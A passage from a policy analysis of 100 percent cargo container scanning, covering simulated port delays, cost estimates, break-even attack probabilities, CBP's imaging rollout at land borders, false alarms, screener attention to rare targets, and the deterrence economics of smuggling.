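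The researchers knew when each container had entered and left the terminal. They added simulated inspections to this history and counted a container as delayed if its inspection would have ended after the container was actually loaded onto its ship. This let them use the real peaks in traffic, which matter because arrivals could vary fivefold from one hour to the next.

They compared two policies. The first followed the Container Security Initiative, in which officers choose a few US-bound containers and have them pulled from the stacks for a careful check during the last 24 hours before loading. In the second, adapted from the pilot, every container passed through a radiation detector and a medium-energy X-ray machine on arrival, whatever its destination. Containers that set off an alarm went to a more advanced radiation detector and a second X-ray, and a powerful X-ray machine was available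 for the few that remained doubtful.

| | Careful check of a few | Quick check of all |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the first check | 20 minutes on average | 25 seconds |
| Equipment at each terminal | One inspection station | Nine drive-through stations, one station for second checks and one powerful X-ray machine |
| Most it could handle at Terminal A | About 5 percent of US-bound containers | All containers |
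| Most it could handle at Terminal B | About 1.5 percent of US-bound containers | All containers |
| Cost per inspected container, Terminal A | $109 | $3 |
| Cost per inspected container, Terminal B | $131 | $2.50 |

Delays at Terminal A rose sharply as officers selected more US-bound containers for the careful check. The check takes 20 minutes, so one station can inspect 72 containers a day. When officers selected 4 percent of US-bound containers, nearly all of those selected made their ships. At 5 percent, about 16 percent of the selected containers missed their ships, by almost seven hours on average. At 7 percent, the station was never idle, the queue kept growing, and more than 99 percent of the selected containers missed their ships.

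More machines would clear the queue, but inspecting every US-bound container would take about 20 stations at Terminal A and about 67 at Terminal B. Adding machines would also do little to lower the unit cost, which fell only from $109 to $92 with two stations at Terminal A.

Under the quick check, about 2,500 containers missed their ships. None of them was bound for the US, and all had originally left within six hours of arriving. The researchers expected shippers to drop such containers off a little earlier. The queue at Terminal A's gates averaged less than one truck, though it reached 145 at its longest that month. It was no longer than 15 trucks 99 percent of the time, so an appointment system could probably handle the peaks.

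A quick check of every container can therefore delay trade less than a slow check of a few. Each drive-through lane can handle 144 containers an hour, while the station for careful checks handles three. Containers stayed at Terminal A for 3.8 days on average, so one that needed a second check after arriving usually had days to spare, while one selected under the slower policy had only 24 hours. The quick check also avoids disturbing the stacks. Terminals arrange containers so that cranes can load a ship in order, and pulling one from the bottom of a stack means moving those above it. Bakshi and colleagues did not simulate this disruption, so the careful check would probably perform worse in practice than in their results.

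### What the favourable result depends on

The 25-second scan time depends on software reading the image. In the pilot, an officer read each image, so a scan took three to five minutes. CBP was still developing software to find suspicious images in 2025. If every truck had to wait three minutes for an officer to read its image, the nine lanes could clear 180 containers an hour at terminals that receive 500 to 600. Trucks could instead drive on while officers read the images elsewhere, but at one minute per image, each terminal would need about ten officers on duty day and night. Bakshi and colleagues put the labour cost of the first scan at one cent per container.

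They also assumed that 5.95 percent of containers would set off an alarm, combining a 5 percent rate for the radiation detectors with 1 percent for the X-ray machines. The station for second checks can handle about 40 containers an hour, so an alarm rate much above 7 percent would overwhelm it unless the terminal bought a second station for about $4.6 million. The radiation rate looks conservative, since Southampton's was well below 2 percent. The X-ray rate has less evidence behind it because it depends on the same unfinished software.

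A low alarm rate doesn't help if the machines miss weapons, and the government keeps their error rates secret. The researchers argued that the quick check should miss no more than the careful one, because its radiation detectors are better and the powerful X-ray machine is available for hard cases. But a container goes to that machine only if it sets off an alarm, so if the weaker X-ray misses a well-shielded weapon, the container won't be sent to the stronger one.

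Five of the nine drive-through stations would stand on the quay to scan containers coming off ships. Nobody had tried this on a large scale, and transshipped containers were the pilot's hardest problem. The researchers also left out the cost of land and assumed that scanning would not slow the terminal's cranes and trucks.

Finally, the $3 price comes from spreading the cost over every container at a very busy terminal. The equipment alone would cost about $50 million. If the cost were spread over only US-bound containers, the price would be about $23 per container at Terminal A and $8 at Terminal B. A small port would have to spread the cost of even a modest system over fewer containers. One drive-through lane costs $4.25 million and lasts five years. At a port like Qasim, which shipped about 29,000 containers to the United States in fiscal year 2008, that would be roughly $36 per container,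 not counting staff or equipment for second checks. This helps explain why CBO's figures are so much higher.

Opponents of the mandate have used much higher estimates of delay. *The Cargo-Screening Clog* (Zuckerman and McNeill, 2010), a Heritage Foundation report, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that full scanning would delay the average container by five and a half hours. The National Association of Manufacturers, quoted by Bakshi and colleagues, estimated that delaying US-bound cargo by one day would cost $5.67 billion a year. At that rate, a delay of five and a half hours would cost about $1.3 billion a year, or $13 billion over ten years, which is more than the low estimate for Option 2.

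An industry group opposed to new rules has reason to choose a high figure, and the calculation assumes that every hour of delay costs the same. A container that would have sat in a stack for four days anyway can be held for five hours and still reach its buyer just as soon. Delay becomes expensive when the container misses its ship, so when the scan happens matters more than how long it takes.

Some costs would be indirect. RAND's *Revisiting 100% Inspection* (2012), a commentary, warned that new rules could lead companies to change the countries they buy from and the ports they use. Those changes would probably make trade less efficient, and neither CBO's estimates nor the simulation includes that cost.

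### If other countries demanded the same

CBP does not routinely scan exports. CBO estimated that if foreign governments insisted that it do so in return for scanning at their ports, Option 1 would cost $37 billion to $63 billion in total, and Option 2 would cost $27 billion to $53 billion.

In both cases the demand would add $15 billion to $31 billion, far more than the $4 billion to $8 billion for imaging every import at US ports. CBP already has scanners and staff for imports but would have to build most of an export system from scratch, which may explain some of the difference. The risk of such a demand also strengthens the case for scanning imports at US ports, since that policy requires nothing of other countries and gives them less reason to retaliate.

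Bakshi and colleagues thought the problem might be manageable. Under their quick check, a terminal scans every container regardless of destination, so American terminals that adopted it would scan exports anyway. This depends on the same software and cooperation from terminal operators as the rest of their proposal.

### How likely must an attack be for full scanning to pay?

Since nobody knows how likely an attack is, economists often ask how likely one would have to be to justify the expense of scanning. Martonosi, Ortiz and Willis (2005) took this approach in *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America's Ports* and concluded that scanning every container was cost-effective only if the damage from an attack or its likelihood was quite high. They added that land and labour costs could rule it out altogether unless the technology improved significantly.

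CBO's figures allow a similar calculation. Let *p* be the chance per year that someone ships a container holding a weapon that will go off unless officers stop it. Let *s* be the share of such shipments that full scanning would stop and the present system would miss. If an attack does damage *D* and full scanning adds *C* to annual costs, scanning pays when *p × s × D* is greater than *C*, so the break-even value of *p* is *C / (s × D)*.

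Estimates of *D* vary widely. According to Henderson, a researcher at MITRE, estimates of the immediate economic cost of a nuclear explosion in a major US port exceed $1 trillion. Bakshi and colleagues cited a range of $55 billion to $220 billion. A dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, might do $40 billion of damage.

The value of *s* is also a guess. *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* (Wein, Wilkins and colleagues, 2006) modelled eleven layers of security and estimated that the system then had only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a smuggled weapon. If full scanning raised that chance to 60 percent, *s* would be one half. That value is generous today, because nearly every container now passes a radiation detector before leaving a US port.

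The table shows the average interval between attempts at which each policy breaks even. If attempts come more often than that, the policy's benefits exceed its costs. The calculations set *s* to one half and use the middle of each CBO cost range, minus the cost of current imaging where the new system would replace it.

| Policy | Extra cost per year | $1 trillion of damage | $200 billion of damage | $40 billion of damage |
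|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 453 foreign ports | $2.6 billion | One attempt in 190 years | One in 38 years | One in 8 years |
| 121 foreign ports | $1.6 billion | One in 310 years | One in 63 years | One in 13 years |
| All 74 US ports | $0.6 billion | One in 830 years | One in 170 years | One in 33 years |

The last row is too favorable to the US ports, because *s* would be close to zero for a bomb that went off before its container reached the scanner.

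Someone who expects one attempt per century to send a nuclear weapon by container, and expects $1 trillion in damage, should favour even the most expensive policy. If they expect $200 billion in damage instead, they should reject scanning abroad but might accept it in the United States. Against dirty bombs alone, none of the policies is worth its cost at that frequency.

The break-even point varies by a factor of about four depending on the policy, and by a factor of 25 depending on the damage estimate. The value of *s* could matter nearly as much. If full scanning stopped only 5 percent more attempts, attempts would have to be ten times as frequent as the table shows for scanning to break even. Scanning could stop that few if the machines missed shielded weapons or if attackers used other routes. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) noted that US efforts to detect incoming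 nuclear material remain almost entirely at official ports of entry, although smugglers also move other goods elsewhere. Better estimates of scanner prices would therefore do little to settle the dispute.

The calculation leaves out some benefits. Images of every container would also reveal drugs and false declarations. *Thwarting Nuclear Terrorism Through Container Inspections*, a shorter article by Bakshi, Flynn and Gans, points out that stored scans could help investigators find where a weapon entered the supply chain, so that ports could reopen sooner after an attack.

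Deterrence may be the largest benefit, and Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, calculated how large it would have to be. They studied radiation detectors rather than imaging, with a dirty bomb as the threat. They assumed a 10 percent chance that someone would try to smuggle radiological material in a container within ten years and, if it got through, an even chance of a $40 billion attack. That works out to an expected loss of $10 for each of the 204 million containers projected over that period.

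On these assumptions, even perfect protection would be worth at most $10 per container. Imaging at foreign ports would cost more than that, at $80 to $220 per container. For a nuclear attack costing $1 trillion, with the same probabilities, the limit would be $250, and all of CBO's options would cost less. But a terrorist group would find a nuclear weapon much harder to obtain than the material for a dirty bomb, so the probability of a nuclear attack should be lower.

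The radiation check cost $6 per container, but false alarms made it hard to justify. Harmless goods such as ceramic tiles set off the detector in 2.5 percent of containers, and opening a container cost $600, including the delay. Even after an alarm, the chance of a real threat was about 1 in 60 million. Opening the container would prevent about $290 of expected damage, less than half the cost of opening it.

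Merrick and McLay found that screening would still be worth its cost if terrorists were at least 1.6 times as likely to use a container without CBP screening as with it. The threshold fell to 1.24 if an attack cost $100 billion and rose to 3.4 if it cost $10 billion. They suggested that officials need only judge whether the real ratio is above or below the threshold, which is easier than estimating it exactly. They also found that the case for screening was stronger if officials cared about an attack's effect on support for terrorist groups as well as its cost.

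The threshold of 1.6 assumes, however, that CBP runs the detectors but does not open the containers that set them off, because opening them costs too much. The detectors would do little to deter a smuggler who learned this. If officers opened every container that raised an alarm, the total cost based on the same inputs would be about $24 per container, including losses from the attacks that still got through. Terrorists would then have to be about 2.4 times as likely to use an unscreened container for the check to pay for itself.

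## What happens where every vehicle or container is scanned?

The United States already scans nearly all of some types of traffic, so there is evidence on full scanning beyond simulations and the foreign-port pilot. CBP checks almost every sea container for radiation before it leaves a US port and images almost every container that enters by rail. Airlines and certified companies check the cargo on passenger aircraft. A much smaller share of road vehicles is imaged, although Congress asked in 2021 for a plan to image every car and truck at the land borders by 2027.

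| Flow | Check | Share checked | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea containers leaving US ports | Radiation detection | 99 percent or more | CBP |
| Rail containers entering by land | Imaging | 98 to 99 percent | CBP |
| Cargo on passenger aircraft | Imaging, explosives detectors, dogs or a search by hand | 100 percent required | Certified companies and airlines |
| Trucks entering from Mexico | Imaging | 32 percent in February 2025 | CBP |
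| Cars entering from Mexico | Imaging | 9 percent in February 2025 | CBP |

### Sea containers and freight trains

DHS began installing radiation detectors at ports of entry in October 2002, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006). Installation was slow at seaports, where CBP needed agreements with port operators. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2013) reported that by fiscal year 2011 CBP was checking about 24.3 million containers a year at land and sea ports combined.

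Radiation detectors are suited to scanning every container because they emit no radiation, so truck drivers can stay in the cab as they drive past on the way out of the port. The detectors also raise alarms automatically, so nobody has to study an image of each container. As in the foreign-port pilot, an officer then checks any truck that sets off an alarm with a handheld device. Geelhood, Ely and colleagues wrote in *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* that the difficulty is making the first check catch nearly every threat without producing too many alarms for the second check to handle.

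Trains are even easier to cover, because they can't avoid the scanner by taking another lane. In January 2025 CBP had 25 rail imaging systems at land crossings, according to GAO. A train moves slowly through the machine while an officer looks at the images. If something seems wrong, CBP stops the train or sends it to the nearest rail yard, where the suspect container is taken off for a closer check. About 3.6 million rail containers entered by land in fiscal year 2024.

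The 99 percent figure for rail doesn't measure image quality. Many of the older rail machines use gamma rays, which penetrate four to six inches of steel, while high-energy X-rays penetrate 11 to 13 inches. Trains carry a lot of dense goods, so an old machine can image a container without showing much of what is inside. CBP is replacing the machines at 12 crossings. It expected to finish by the end of fiscal year 2024, but the last replacement is now due in December 2029. The replacement in El Paso was supposed to cost about $4 million, but CBP later reported that it needed another $17.6 million. The new machines will improve the images, but the share of containers imaged will stay about the same.

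### Cargo on passenger aircraft

The 2007 law that required foreign ports to scan sea containers also covered cargo in the holds of passenger aircraft. It required the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, to have half of this cargo checked within 18 months and all of it within three years, to a standard comparable with that for passengers' suitcases. Aviation law calls these checks "screening", but the term here means a physical or technical check of the goods, not just a review of the paperwork.

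TSA met the final deadline, August 2010, for flights leaving US airports by spreading the work along the supply chain. Much air cargo reaches the airport already stacked on pallets, and TSA-approved equipment could not check a full pallet, so airlines would have had to take the pallets apart shortly before departure. TSA instead certified shippers, warehouses and freight forwarders (firms that arrange transport for others) to check individual pieces before they were stacked. These companies must then protect the cargo from tampering until it reaches the airline. The airline must check any cargo that arrives unchecked before it may fly.

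TSA took longer to require full checks on inbound flights, waiting until December 2012 because it had to rely on foreign governments and on airlines loading abroad.

The arrangement depends on companies doing the work properly when no officer is watching. A separate programme for inbound air cargo gives some idea of the risk. Airlines send CBP six items of data before loading, and CBP refers suspicious shipments back to them for more information or a closer check. In a random sample of 309 referrals from fiscal years 2017 and 2018, the DHS Inspector General found that airlines had not fully resolved 138, or 45 percent, before the cargo left for the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*. The Inspector General blamed inadequate procedures at CBP and TSA. These were data referrals on all kinds of inbound aircraft, so the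 figure is not a failure rate for the certified companies.

Scanning every parcel also does not guarantee that the equipment will detect explosives. TSA tested an air cargo scanner at the UPS hub in Louisville, Kentucky, where it inspected up to 4,000 parcels a day. TSA could not use live explosives there, so it measured image quality with the manufacturer's test kit and compared the results with earlier laboratory tests. GAO objected that TSA had never shown that the kit was a valid substitute for explosives.

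### Cars and trucks at the land borders

The Securing America's Ports Act of 2021 required CBP to produce a plan for imaging every passenger vehicle, commercial vehicle and freight train at the land borders by 2027, but it did not require CBP to carry out the plan.

CBP previously used its large imaging machines mostly on vehicles that an officer had already picked out at the inspection booth. The new machines, called portals, stand in front of the booth. A driver passes through the portal, an officer in a command centre reads the image, and the officer at the booth receives the result. CBP scans cars with low-energy X-rays so that people can stay inside, and scans trucks with low energy on the cab and higher energy on the trailer. The truck portals can handle 50 vehicles an hour instead of seven, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection*. Coverage is still incomplete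 at crossings with portals because drivers may choose a lane without one, GAO director Benedict (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Border Security*. Officers at each port decide how to inspect vehicles in those lanes.

The share of vehicles imaged on the southwest border has grown, but from a very low start:

| | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2024 | February 2025 | Target for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
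| Passenger vehicles | 2 percent | 8 percent | 9 percent | 40 percent |
| Commercial vehicles | 16 percent | 27 percent | 32 percent | 70 percent |

CBP first planned to image 90 percent of commercial vehicles there, using $520 million that Congress had already provided. A year later, it lowered the target to 70 percent and said it needed about $221 million more. Chad Wolf, then acting Secretary of Homeland Security, had promised 72 percent within a few years, according to Defense Daily's *CBP To Significantly Expand Cargo, Vehicle Screening On Southwest Border*.

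GAO's percentages conflict with the official tally for fiscal year 2024 quoted by the Congressional Research Service, which says CBP imaged 1 percent of passenger vehicles and 15 percent of trucks. The tally's nationwide coverage can't explain the difference for passenger vehicles. GAO's figures imply that about 76 million of them crossed the southwest border that year. Eight percent of those is about 6 million, which is 6 percent of the 98.4 million passenger vehicles that entered the country by land, even if CBP imaged none on the Canadian border. The tally may contain old numbers, because its 1 and 15 percent closely match what CBO reported in 2020. The figure of 2 percent for sea containers comes from the same tally, so it is somewhat suspect too.

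CBP estimated that it would need 434 new large imaging systems to cover both land borders. By February 2025 it had 52 fully working.

| Type | Needed for full coverage | Bought or on order | Fully working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car portals | 337 | 96 | 35 |
| Truck portals | 65 | 45 | 17 |
| High-energy rail systems | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | **434** | **153** | **52** |

CBP therefore had about an eighth of what it needed, and would have only about a third even if it finished all 153.

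### Why the land crossings cost more and took longer

Installation, including concrete and cables, added more to the overruns than the machines did. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, the price of a truck portal rose from $4.0 million to $4.3 million, and the price of a car portal fell from $2.2 million to $1.2 million. Over the same period, the estimated cost of installing a truck portal rose from $1.3 million to $4.1 million. By October 2024, CBP expected to pay between $4.2 million and $9.7 million to install each remaining truck portal, so installation could cost twice as much as the scanner.

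Each crossing had its own problems. Some needed new buildings for the officers who read the images, or new power and data lines. At Columbus, New Mexico, construction broke a water line. Machines that had passed their factory tests failed on site because of heat, sand and wind. At one crossing in Texas, CBP removed three car portals after finding they would not work alongside another vendor's undercarriage scanners.

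The new machines can also interfere with the radiation detectors already at the crossings. At truck portals, CBP can briefly pause the detector while the X-ray is on, or pause the X-ray while the detector is on. At car portals, CBP has used only distance and shielding to prevent interference, and the busiest crossings have little room for either.

Partly for this reason, CBP's plans left out nine passenger crossings on the southwest border. The nine handled 38 percent of the border's passenger vehicles and included the two busiest crossings, San Ysidro and Otay Mesa in California. San Ysidro alone took 15.1 million vehicles in fiscal year 2024. A smuggler can avoid the portals by using one of these crossings, so the gap may be more serious than their share of traffic implies.

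In a June 2025 report, the DHS Inspector General found that CBP had installed only 50 of the 150 large fixed scanners it had bought since 2020. Another 21 had reached their ports but not been installed, 31 were still under construction, and 43 were in storage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. CBP could not say what had happened to the other five. FedScoop's *Powerful scanners to spot drugs, weapons at the border are stuck in storage* reported that some machines had been in storage for more than a thousand days.

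Installed machines were also often idle. Of 361 large systems on the Mexican border, 166 were out of order at some point between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, for up to 344 days. CBP wanted each system to be available 95 percent of the time, and about half met this target in fiscal year 2024. Officials at all four field offices GAO visited said they sometimes lacked the staff to use the new portals fully. One port had received portals but not the additional officers needed to read the images, and some of its truck portals were switched off when GAO visited.

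### The position in late 2026

CBP had 405 large imaging systems at air, sea and land ports in December 2025, and Sabatino testified that it planned to add 38 by the end of September 2026. CBP was also due to image 40 percent of cars and 70 percent of trucks on the southwest border by then, but it does not appear to have published a figure showing whether it did. In June, Senator Hassan asked for the current imaging rates, the share of machines not in use and the number of officers needed for full coverage. She acknowledged that CBP had taken some equipment out of storage.

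The nine missing crossings will stay out of the plan for some time. In July 2026 CBP told GAO it was making progress on the interference problem. DHS had tested a solution at the factory in December 2025 and intended to begin trials at a large southwestern port by the end of 2026. If the trials go well, CBP expects to start installing the solution in 2028. Where space is too tight, CBP will consider placing machines behind the booths. It plans to revise its deployment plans by September 2028, which is after Congress's target year for complete coverage.

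CBP has also stopped measuring its inspection of "high-risk" cargo. It replaced the two performance measures that GAO had found unclear with the average length of a breakdown and the average time between breakdowns. GAO accepted this because the new measures help CBP manage its contractors, but Congress can't use them to learn what share of dangerous cargo goes through the machines.

### What the working systems have in common

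The three flows with nearly full coverage have advantages over the foreign-port mandate. For the most part, one government can order the scans. Each scan is quick compared with the journey, and someone is required to pay for it. At seaports and on the railways, traffic passes through a narrow point where a scanner can stand.

Air cargo shows that everything can be checked without a narrow point that all goods must pass through. Goods come from many places and reach the airport in a form that is hard to check, so TSA moved the check to where they were easier to handle. This worked because airlines could refuse unchecked cargo. Shippers who wanted their cargo to fly had to pay for the check, so it did not depend on Congress funding the machines.

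Traffic at the land borders passes through narrow points under a single government, but scanning there still fell behind. Portals are fast but need space, and another federal agency, the General Services Administration, owns and operates 122 of the 186 land crossings. No one faces a penalty if a vehicle crosses without an image. CBP received nearly $2.12 billion for its imaging programme from fiscal years 2019 through 2024, including operating costs. When installation costs rose, it lowered its target and asked for more money. CBO had expected the southwest border to reach full coverage near the end of the decade if funding continued at the 2020 level.

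Four cases are too few to prove which condition matters most. CBP also benefited from being able to start small on the land borders and learn from mistakes, which the law for foreign ports did not really allow. But the comparison suggests that the obligation to pay deserves more attention than it got in 2007, when Congress ordered foreign ports to scan containers without saying who would pay.

### The work after the scan

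When every container is scanned, even a small error rate produces a lot of work. Suppose CBP imaged all 12 million containers that CBO counted, and officers or software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones. That would be 120,000 false alarms a year, or about 330 a day. If opening a container costs $600 including the delay, as Merrick and McLay assume, opening all 120,000 would cost $72 million a year.

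Suppose also that 1 container in 10,000 held drugs and that officers recognised 80 percent of those loads in the images. They would find 960 loads a year and open 126 containers for each one. If one container that year held a nuclear weapon and its image raised an alarm, that alarm would be one of about 120,000.

Harmless cargo such as building materials can set off radiation detectors because it can contain natural uranium or thorium, as the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2016) explained. According to HSToday, between 2 and 4 percent of containers carry enough natural radioactivity to trigger an alarm. At 13 million sea containers a year, that would mean 260,000 to 520,000 alarms.

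The laboratory developed new settings that make the detectors ignore more low-level radiation. CBP had introduced them at its 26 top seaports and 16 important land crossings by early 2016. Alarms fell by an average of 78 percent at the seaports and 44 percent at the land crossings, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016). A 78 percent reduction would lower the estimate for sea containers to between 57,000 and 114,000 alarms a year. Fewer alarms are an improvement only if the detectors still respond to weapons material, which can't be determined from the number of alarms.

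Radiation alarms are manageable mainly because the second check is quick. In the foreign-port pilot, identifying a source with a handheld device took five to ten minutes. At that speed, 520,000 alarms would need no more than about 87,000 hours of work, or roughly 48 full-time officers. Emptying and repacking a container to check a suspicious X-ray image takes far longer, so the same number of suspicious images would require much more work.

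DHS has had trouble keeping the alarm rate down while renewing its equipment. It once intended to replace all of its nearly 1,400 detectors, but after studies found that they could last until at least 2030, it narrowed the plan to upgrading those at busy ports, GAO (2016) reported. The upgrade was meant partly to distinguish better between threats and harmless cargo. In tests, however, harmless cargo set off the new detectors more often than planned, CBP officials told GAO, according to HSToday.

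At the land crossings there are real numbers for what happens after an X-ray image. In fiscal year 2024, images from the portals in front of the booths led officers to send almost 28,000 passenger vehicles and more than 15,000 commercial vehicles for a second inspection. CBP counted seizures involving these portals for a different period, May 2024 to May 2025:

| | Sent for second inspection, fiscal year 2024 | Seizures, May 2024 to May 2025 | Drugs seized |
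|---|---|---|---|
| Car portals | Almost 28,000 | 48 | More than 1,100 kg |
| Truck portals | More than 15,000 | 34 | More than 9,400 kg |

The two periods overlap by only about five months, and CBP was adding portals throughout, so these numbers allow only a rough estimate of the success rate. It comes to about one seizure for every 580 cars and one for every 440 trucks that officers pulled aside because of an image.

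The same data give a rough false alarm rate for cars. If CBP still imaged 2 percent of passenger vehicles after the booth in fiscal year 2024, as it did in 2020, the portals before the booth would have imaged the other 6 percent, or about 4.6 million vehicles. Officers pulled aside about 0.6 percent of the cars imaged by these portals and found contraband in roughly one of every 100,000 imaged. A false alarm rate of 1 percent for sea containers is therefore a realistic assumption, although a container full of mixed freight is harder to read than a car.

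CBP got far more seizures per image from vehicles that officers already suspected. In fiscal year 2020, second inspections at San Ysidro, Otay Mesa and Nogales produced nearly 40 percent of all seizures at land ports, although CBP imaged less than 1 percent of passenger traffic there. This supports selecting vehicles first, but less strongly than it appears to, because the seizures were partly due to whatever made the officers suspicious, and nobody knows how many loads passed the booth unnoticed.

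The portals also look better when measured by the weight of drugs than by the number of seizures. Together they were involved in finding about 10,500 kilograms in a year, most of it in 34 trucks. All of CBP's large imaging systems, at sea and on land, led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds, or about 50,000 kilograms, in fiscal year 2025. The portals account for around a fifth of that total, though the two figures again cover different periods.

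Reading the images would also take a lot of staff. About 111 million cars and trucks entered by land in fiscal year 2024. At one minute per image, that would take about 1.9 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 officers. CBP's field operations office has nearly 34,000 personnel, so this is possible, but it would have to move those officers from other work or hire new ones.

### Why people miss rare targets

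An officer who looks at 100,000 images for each seizure may also stop noticing what is in them because of what psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, even if it is no harder to see.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated that people miss an object more often when it rarely appears. They showed volunteers computer displays of 3 to 18 objects against a noisy background and asked whether one of the objects was a tool. They varied how often a tool was present but kept the displays equally difficult.

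| Displays containing a tool | Tools that volunteers missed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7 percent |
| 10 percent | 16 percent |
| 1 percent | 30 percent |

Volunteers gave up sooner when tools were rare. They learned that "no" was nearly always right and began to answer "no" in less time than they typically needed to find a tool. This saves effort and produces few errors overall, since always answering "no" would be right 99 percent of the time when only 1 percent of searches included a tool.

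Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They thought volunteers often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tried the same remedy with simulated X-rays of luggage, which are more cluttered than the simple displays Fleck and Mitroff used. Corrections helped somewhat, but people still missed many rare targets. Cargo images are more like the luggage X-rays, so letting screeners correct their answers would probably not be enough.

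Training does not remove the effect either. Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners in 2013. In 2014, Mitroff and Biggs used data from a mobile phone game in which players look for forbidden objects in X-rayed bags. Players found about 92 percent of the objects that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent.

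None of these experiments measured customs officers reading cargo images, and the game's players had less at stake than officers do. Officers look for anything unusual rather than for one listed object, and they see plenty of harmless oddities, which may keep them alert. But drugs appear in portal images far less often than the rarest objects did in the game, and a nuclear weapon has never appeared. An officer who finds 80 percent of test objects in a training session may well find a smaller share after months of ordinary cargo.

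In other experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target. They miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, but they can still tell targets from other objects equally well. Several attempts to change this behaviour failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit carried over to later periods when targets were rare. Airports use a related method, in which software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. A customs service could do the same with cargo images, which would also let it estimate how much its officers miss.

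### Software that reads the images

CBP wants software to take over part of this work. In 2023 it awarded three contracts for algorithms that mark anomalies in images of vehicles and their contents, and a fourth for an independent review. Another DHS office awarded two contracts for software to detect nuclear and radiological threats. CBP had not deployed the anomaly software by September 2025, and in April 2026 it asked companies for information on "Artificial Intelligence for Image Adjudication", according to Hassan's letter. Agencies usually make such requests before deciding what to buy.

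Older equipment is one obstacle. Each manufacturer's machines have their own viewing program, and these programs cannot attach an officer's decision to the image. That makes it harder to assemble the large collection of images, labelled with what officers thought and what they found, that a learning system needs. CBP is trying to buy a common viewer and a platform that would link images from all manufacturers with cargo manifests. It has wanted a common viewer since at least 2017, and it closed its first request for commercial bids on both systems in January 2025.

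CBP has not published error rates for any image-reading software, but academic results show what is possible for cars, which are an easy target because they are large and have a familiar shape. Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to find cars in X-ray images of cargo, because criminals often ship stolen cars in containers. It found every car in the test and wrongly flagged 0.22 percent of the other images. At that rate, scanning 12 million containers a year would produce about 26,000 false alarms. Drugs would be harder to find because a few kilograms can take any shape, and software that looks for drugs, guns and shielding at once would produce false alarms from each search.

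For now, officers make every decision that follows a scan. They judge whether a shape in the image is suspicious and whether to send the vehicle for a second inspection. There they try to locate the object with dogs, handheld X-ray devices or meters that measure the density of a door panel or tyre. Then they decide whether to unload the cargo or drill into the vehicle. CBP has begun to move the first of these decisions from the crossing to remote command centres, where officers read the images.

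Software could help these officers by putting the most suspicious images at the front of the queue, while officers still looked at all of them. This would save little time, but targets would be less rare during some stretches of work, which should help officers notice more of them.

The software could instead clear most images on its own. If CBP imaged all 12 million containers a year and the software cleared 95 percent of them, officers would have 600,000 images left to read, as many as CBP took in 2016, when it imaged 5 percent of containers. But no person would look at the other 11.4 million, so a weapon that the software failed to recognise would leave the port much as if CBP had never imaged the container.

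## How do smugglers respond to targeted, random and full inspection?

Inspections can deter smuggling, because a smuggler who expects to lose a load may not send it. Loads that are never sent do not appear in seizure records. Whether a smuggler is deterred depends on what he stands to gain and lose, as well as on how many containers officers check.

### When an attempt stops paying

Suppose a smuggler gains *G* if a load gets through, loses *L* if officers find it, and faces a chance of capture *c*. The average result of an attempt is (1 − *c*) × *G* − *c* × *L*, which is zero when *c* equals *G / (G + L)*. A smuggler who cares only about the average result will give up once the chance of capture exceeds that threshold. The cases below use invented amounts.

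| Smuggler | Gain from success | Loss from capture | Chance of capture that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established importer hiding some undeclared goods | $20,000 | $980,000 in fines and lost business | More than 2 percent |
| Drug trafficker who risks only the load | $10 million | $1 million | More than 91 percent |
| Group with a weapon, which values success very highly | $100 million | $1 million | More than 99 percent |

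A 5 percent chance of capture is more than enough to deter the importer. It only lowers the trafficker's average profit from $10 million to $9.45 million per load, and the armed group would hardly notice. A capture risk of a few percent can therefore deter most established firms from smuggling, but it does little to deter people who have no business or reputation to protect.

The chance of capture is also lower than the share of containers that officers inspect, because inspections miss some illegal loads. If officers recognise 80 percent of the illegal loads they inspect, they must inspect 2.5 percent of containers to reach the importer's threshold. They cannot reach the trafficker's threshold even by inspecting every container, because he would still make an average of $1.2 million per load. Full inspection would take away most of his profit, but he would stop only if he found the trade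 too risky or too much trouble.

Low inspection rates are more effective against smugglers who ship repeatedly. An importer who faces a 2 percent chance of capture on each of 100 shipments has an 87 percent chance of being caught at least once, while someone who plans a single attack faces only a 2 percent chance. Random examination helps because it gives every smuggled shipment some chance of being caught, whatever its risk score, and it also measures what the score misses.

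Drug traffickers accept heavy losses. At the land borders, large imaging systems helped find contraband or hidden people more than 8,400 times in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, according to GAO. A review of Bier and Haphuriwat's *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* (2011) suggests that criminals probably budget for seizures as a lawful firm budgets for breakages. If so, inspections reduce smuggling when they make it unprofitable, and even a large seizure may be a cost the traffickers had already allowed for.

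### The threat of retaliation

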